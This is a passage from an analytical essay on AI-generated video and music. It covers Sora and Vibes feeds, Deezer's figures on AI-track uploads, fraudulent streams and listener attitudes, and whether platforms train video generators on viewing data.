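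The research firm Sacra's *Why Sora failed* argues that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, not in the Sora app. This agrees with roon's view that an all-AI feed is a worse product than a mixed one. Thompson suggested that a mixed feed could be worse, because viewers have to keep asking whether a clip is real. He found it relaxing that nothing in Vibes was real, and thought mixing might annoy people enough to turn them away from Instagram. A platform could test the effect of mixing by randomly removing generated clips from some users' feeds and measuring total watch time, much as the experiment described by Hu and colleagues removed small creators' videos.

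### Uploads and listening on Deezer

The figures for music are better because Deezer uses software to detect fully AI-generated tracks and publishes their share of uploads and streams. In July 2026, the company announced that these tracks had exceeded half of new uploads at their June peak, with about 90,000 arriving a day (Deezer, 2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* also reports the earlier upload figure and the tracks' share of listening.

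| | Share that is fully AI-generated |
|---|---|
| New uploads, April 2026 | 44% (75,000 tracks a day) |
| New uploads, peak days in June 2026 | over 50% (about 90,000 a day) |
| All streams | 1% to 3% |

Most of those streams may not involve listeners. According to Deezer, up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Streaming services divide royalties partly by how often each track is played, so someone can make money by uploading tracks and paying for bots to play them. For example, a fraudster who generates 10,000 songs and has bots play each one 300 times a month gets three million plays without any single song becoming suspiciously popular.

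If 85% of the AI streams are fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks accounts for only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The real share could be higher, because 85% is an upper figure from 2025. Even so, AI tracks make up a far larger share of uploads than of genuine listening.

Much of this gap has little to do with how well the songs hold listeners. Deezer says people upload these tracks mainly for fraud, and fraudsters have no reason to make songs anyone would enjoy.

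New tracks also compete with every song already in the catalogue. Suppose a quarter of all streams go to songs uploaded in the past year. If half of those songs were AI-made and people liked them as much as the human-made ones, AI tracks would get 12.5% of streams. The actual share is far lower, so competition from older music probably doesn't fully explain it.

Deezer's policy accounts for some of the rest. The company keeps AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners have to find them in other ways. Any kind of music would get fewer plays under that rule on a platform where recommendations account for much of the listening. Deezer's data therefore don't show how AI songs would do if its recommender treated them like other songs.

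The press release *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In a separate survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Many people have apparently saved AI songs without knowing it, so the usual bias against songs labelled "AI" could not have put them off.

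But one track is a low threshold, and someone may have saved it in a library of a thousand songs. Detection errors could also inflate the count. If the software wrongly flagged one human-made song in 10,000 (an assumed rate), almost 10% of people with a thousand human-made songs would appear to have at least one AI track. The share of listening time would therefore be a better measure than the share of libraries.

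People's stated interest in AI music has been falling. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which some people's attitudes changed from positive to negative between May and November, while about a third of people were indifferent. The article also reports no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads. In Deezer's survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, five percentage points fewer than in 2025, and 41% wanted to filter such music out. These answers reflect opinions of AI music as a category, and someone who wants to filter it out may still play a song they saved without knowing it was AI-generated.

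### Has anyone trained a video generator on viewing data?

The table compares how these products used feedback with the advertising system at Kuaishou that Cheng and colleagues describe.

| Product | Who makes the items | Use of audience data | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Users, with prompts | Ranking clips | 1 |
| Vibes | Users, with prompts and remixes | Not published in detail; probably ranking | Probably 1 |
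| AI channels on YouTube | The people who run the channels | YouTube ranks videos; creators can learn from the results | 1, with some of 3 by hand |
| AI tracks on Deezer | Users of music generators such as Suno and Udio | Deezer excludes the tracks from recommendations | None by Deezer |
| Kuaishou's advertising system | Language models that plan videos and call other software | Rewards for training the planning models | 4 |

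Remixing makes Vibes somewhat like a closed-loop search. If a clip of a cat in a spacesuit becomes popular, more people see it and make their own versions, and the feed can then favour the most popular of these. But people choose what to change, often to amuse their friends, and the generator isn't updated based on the results.

Kuaishou has trained part of its generation process on engagement, but only for advertisements. Feedback has also been documented in training the systems that write Meta's ad text and Chai's chatbot replies. None of these systems generates a feed of entertainment videos.

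The evidence for entertainment is closer to conjecture. Sacra argues that the owners of TikTok, YouTube and Kuaishou's apps have an advantage in building video generators because they can train on the videos and their engagement data. This is an analyst's explanation of why Sora lost, and Sacra doesn't specify how the companies use the data. Tandon predicted that YouTube would generate some content for individual viewers.

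Even if Sacra is right, training on engagement data can mean something much weaker than procedure 4. A company might only remove unpopular videos from the training set. In the Gaussian model, the top 1% of videos score 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on average. A generator that imitated them perfectly would produce clips with the same average, far below the best of twenty billion videos, which scores 6.5. Training on engagement data becomes a closed loop only if the company keeps retraining the generator on responses to the clips it generates.

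OpenAI probably had enough viewers to try this. If 500,000 people each watched 50 Sora clips a day, their 25 million daily views would have been enough for about 140 tests a day, each able to detect a 2% difference in watch time. A lack of feedback was therefore probably not the main obstacle. The main obstacles may have been Altman's wish to avoid such a feed and the cost of making the clips.

Platforms have documented their work on ranking much more clearly. According to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026), Meta told investors that its largest Reels ranking update yet had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. The update only improved selection. A company that considers 0.15% worth announcing would have good reason to train a video generator on viewing data for a gain of even 1%, if the clips were cheap enough to make.
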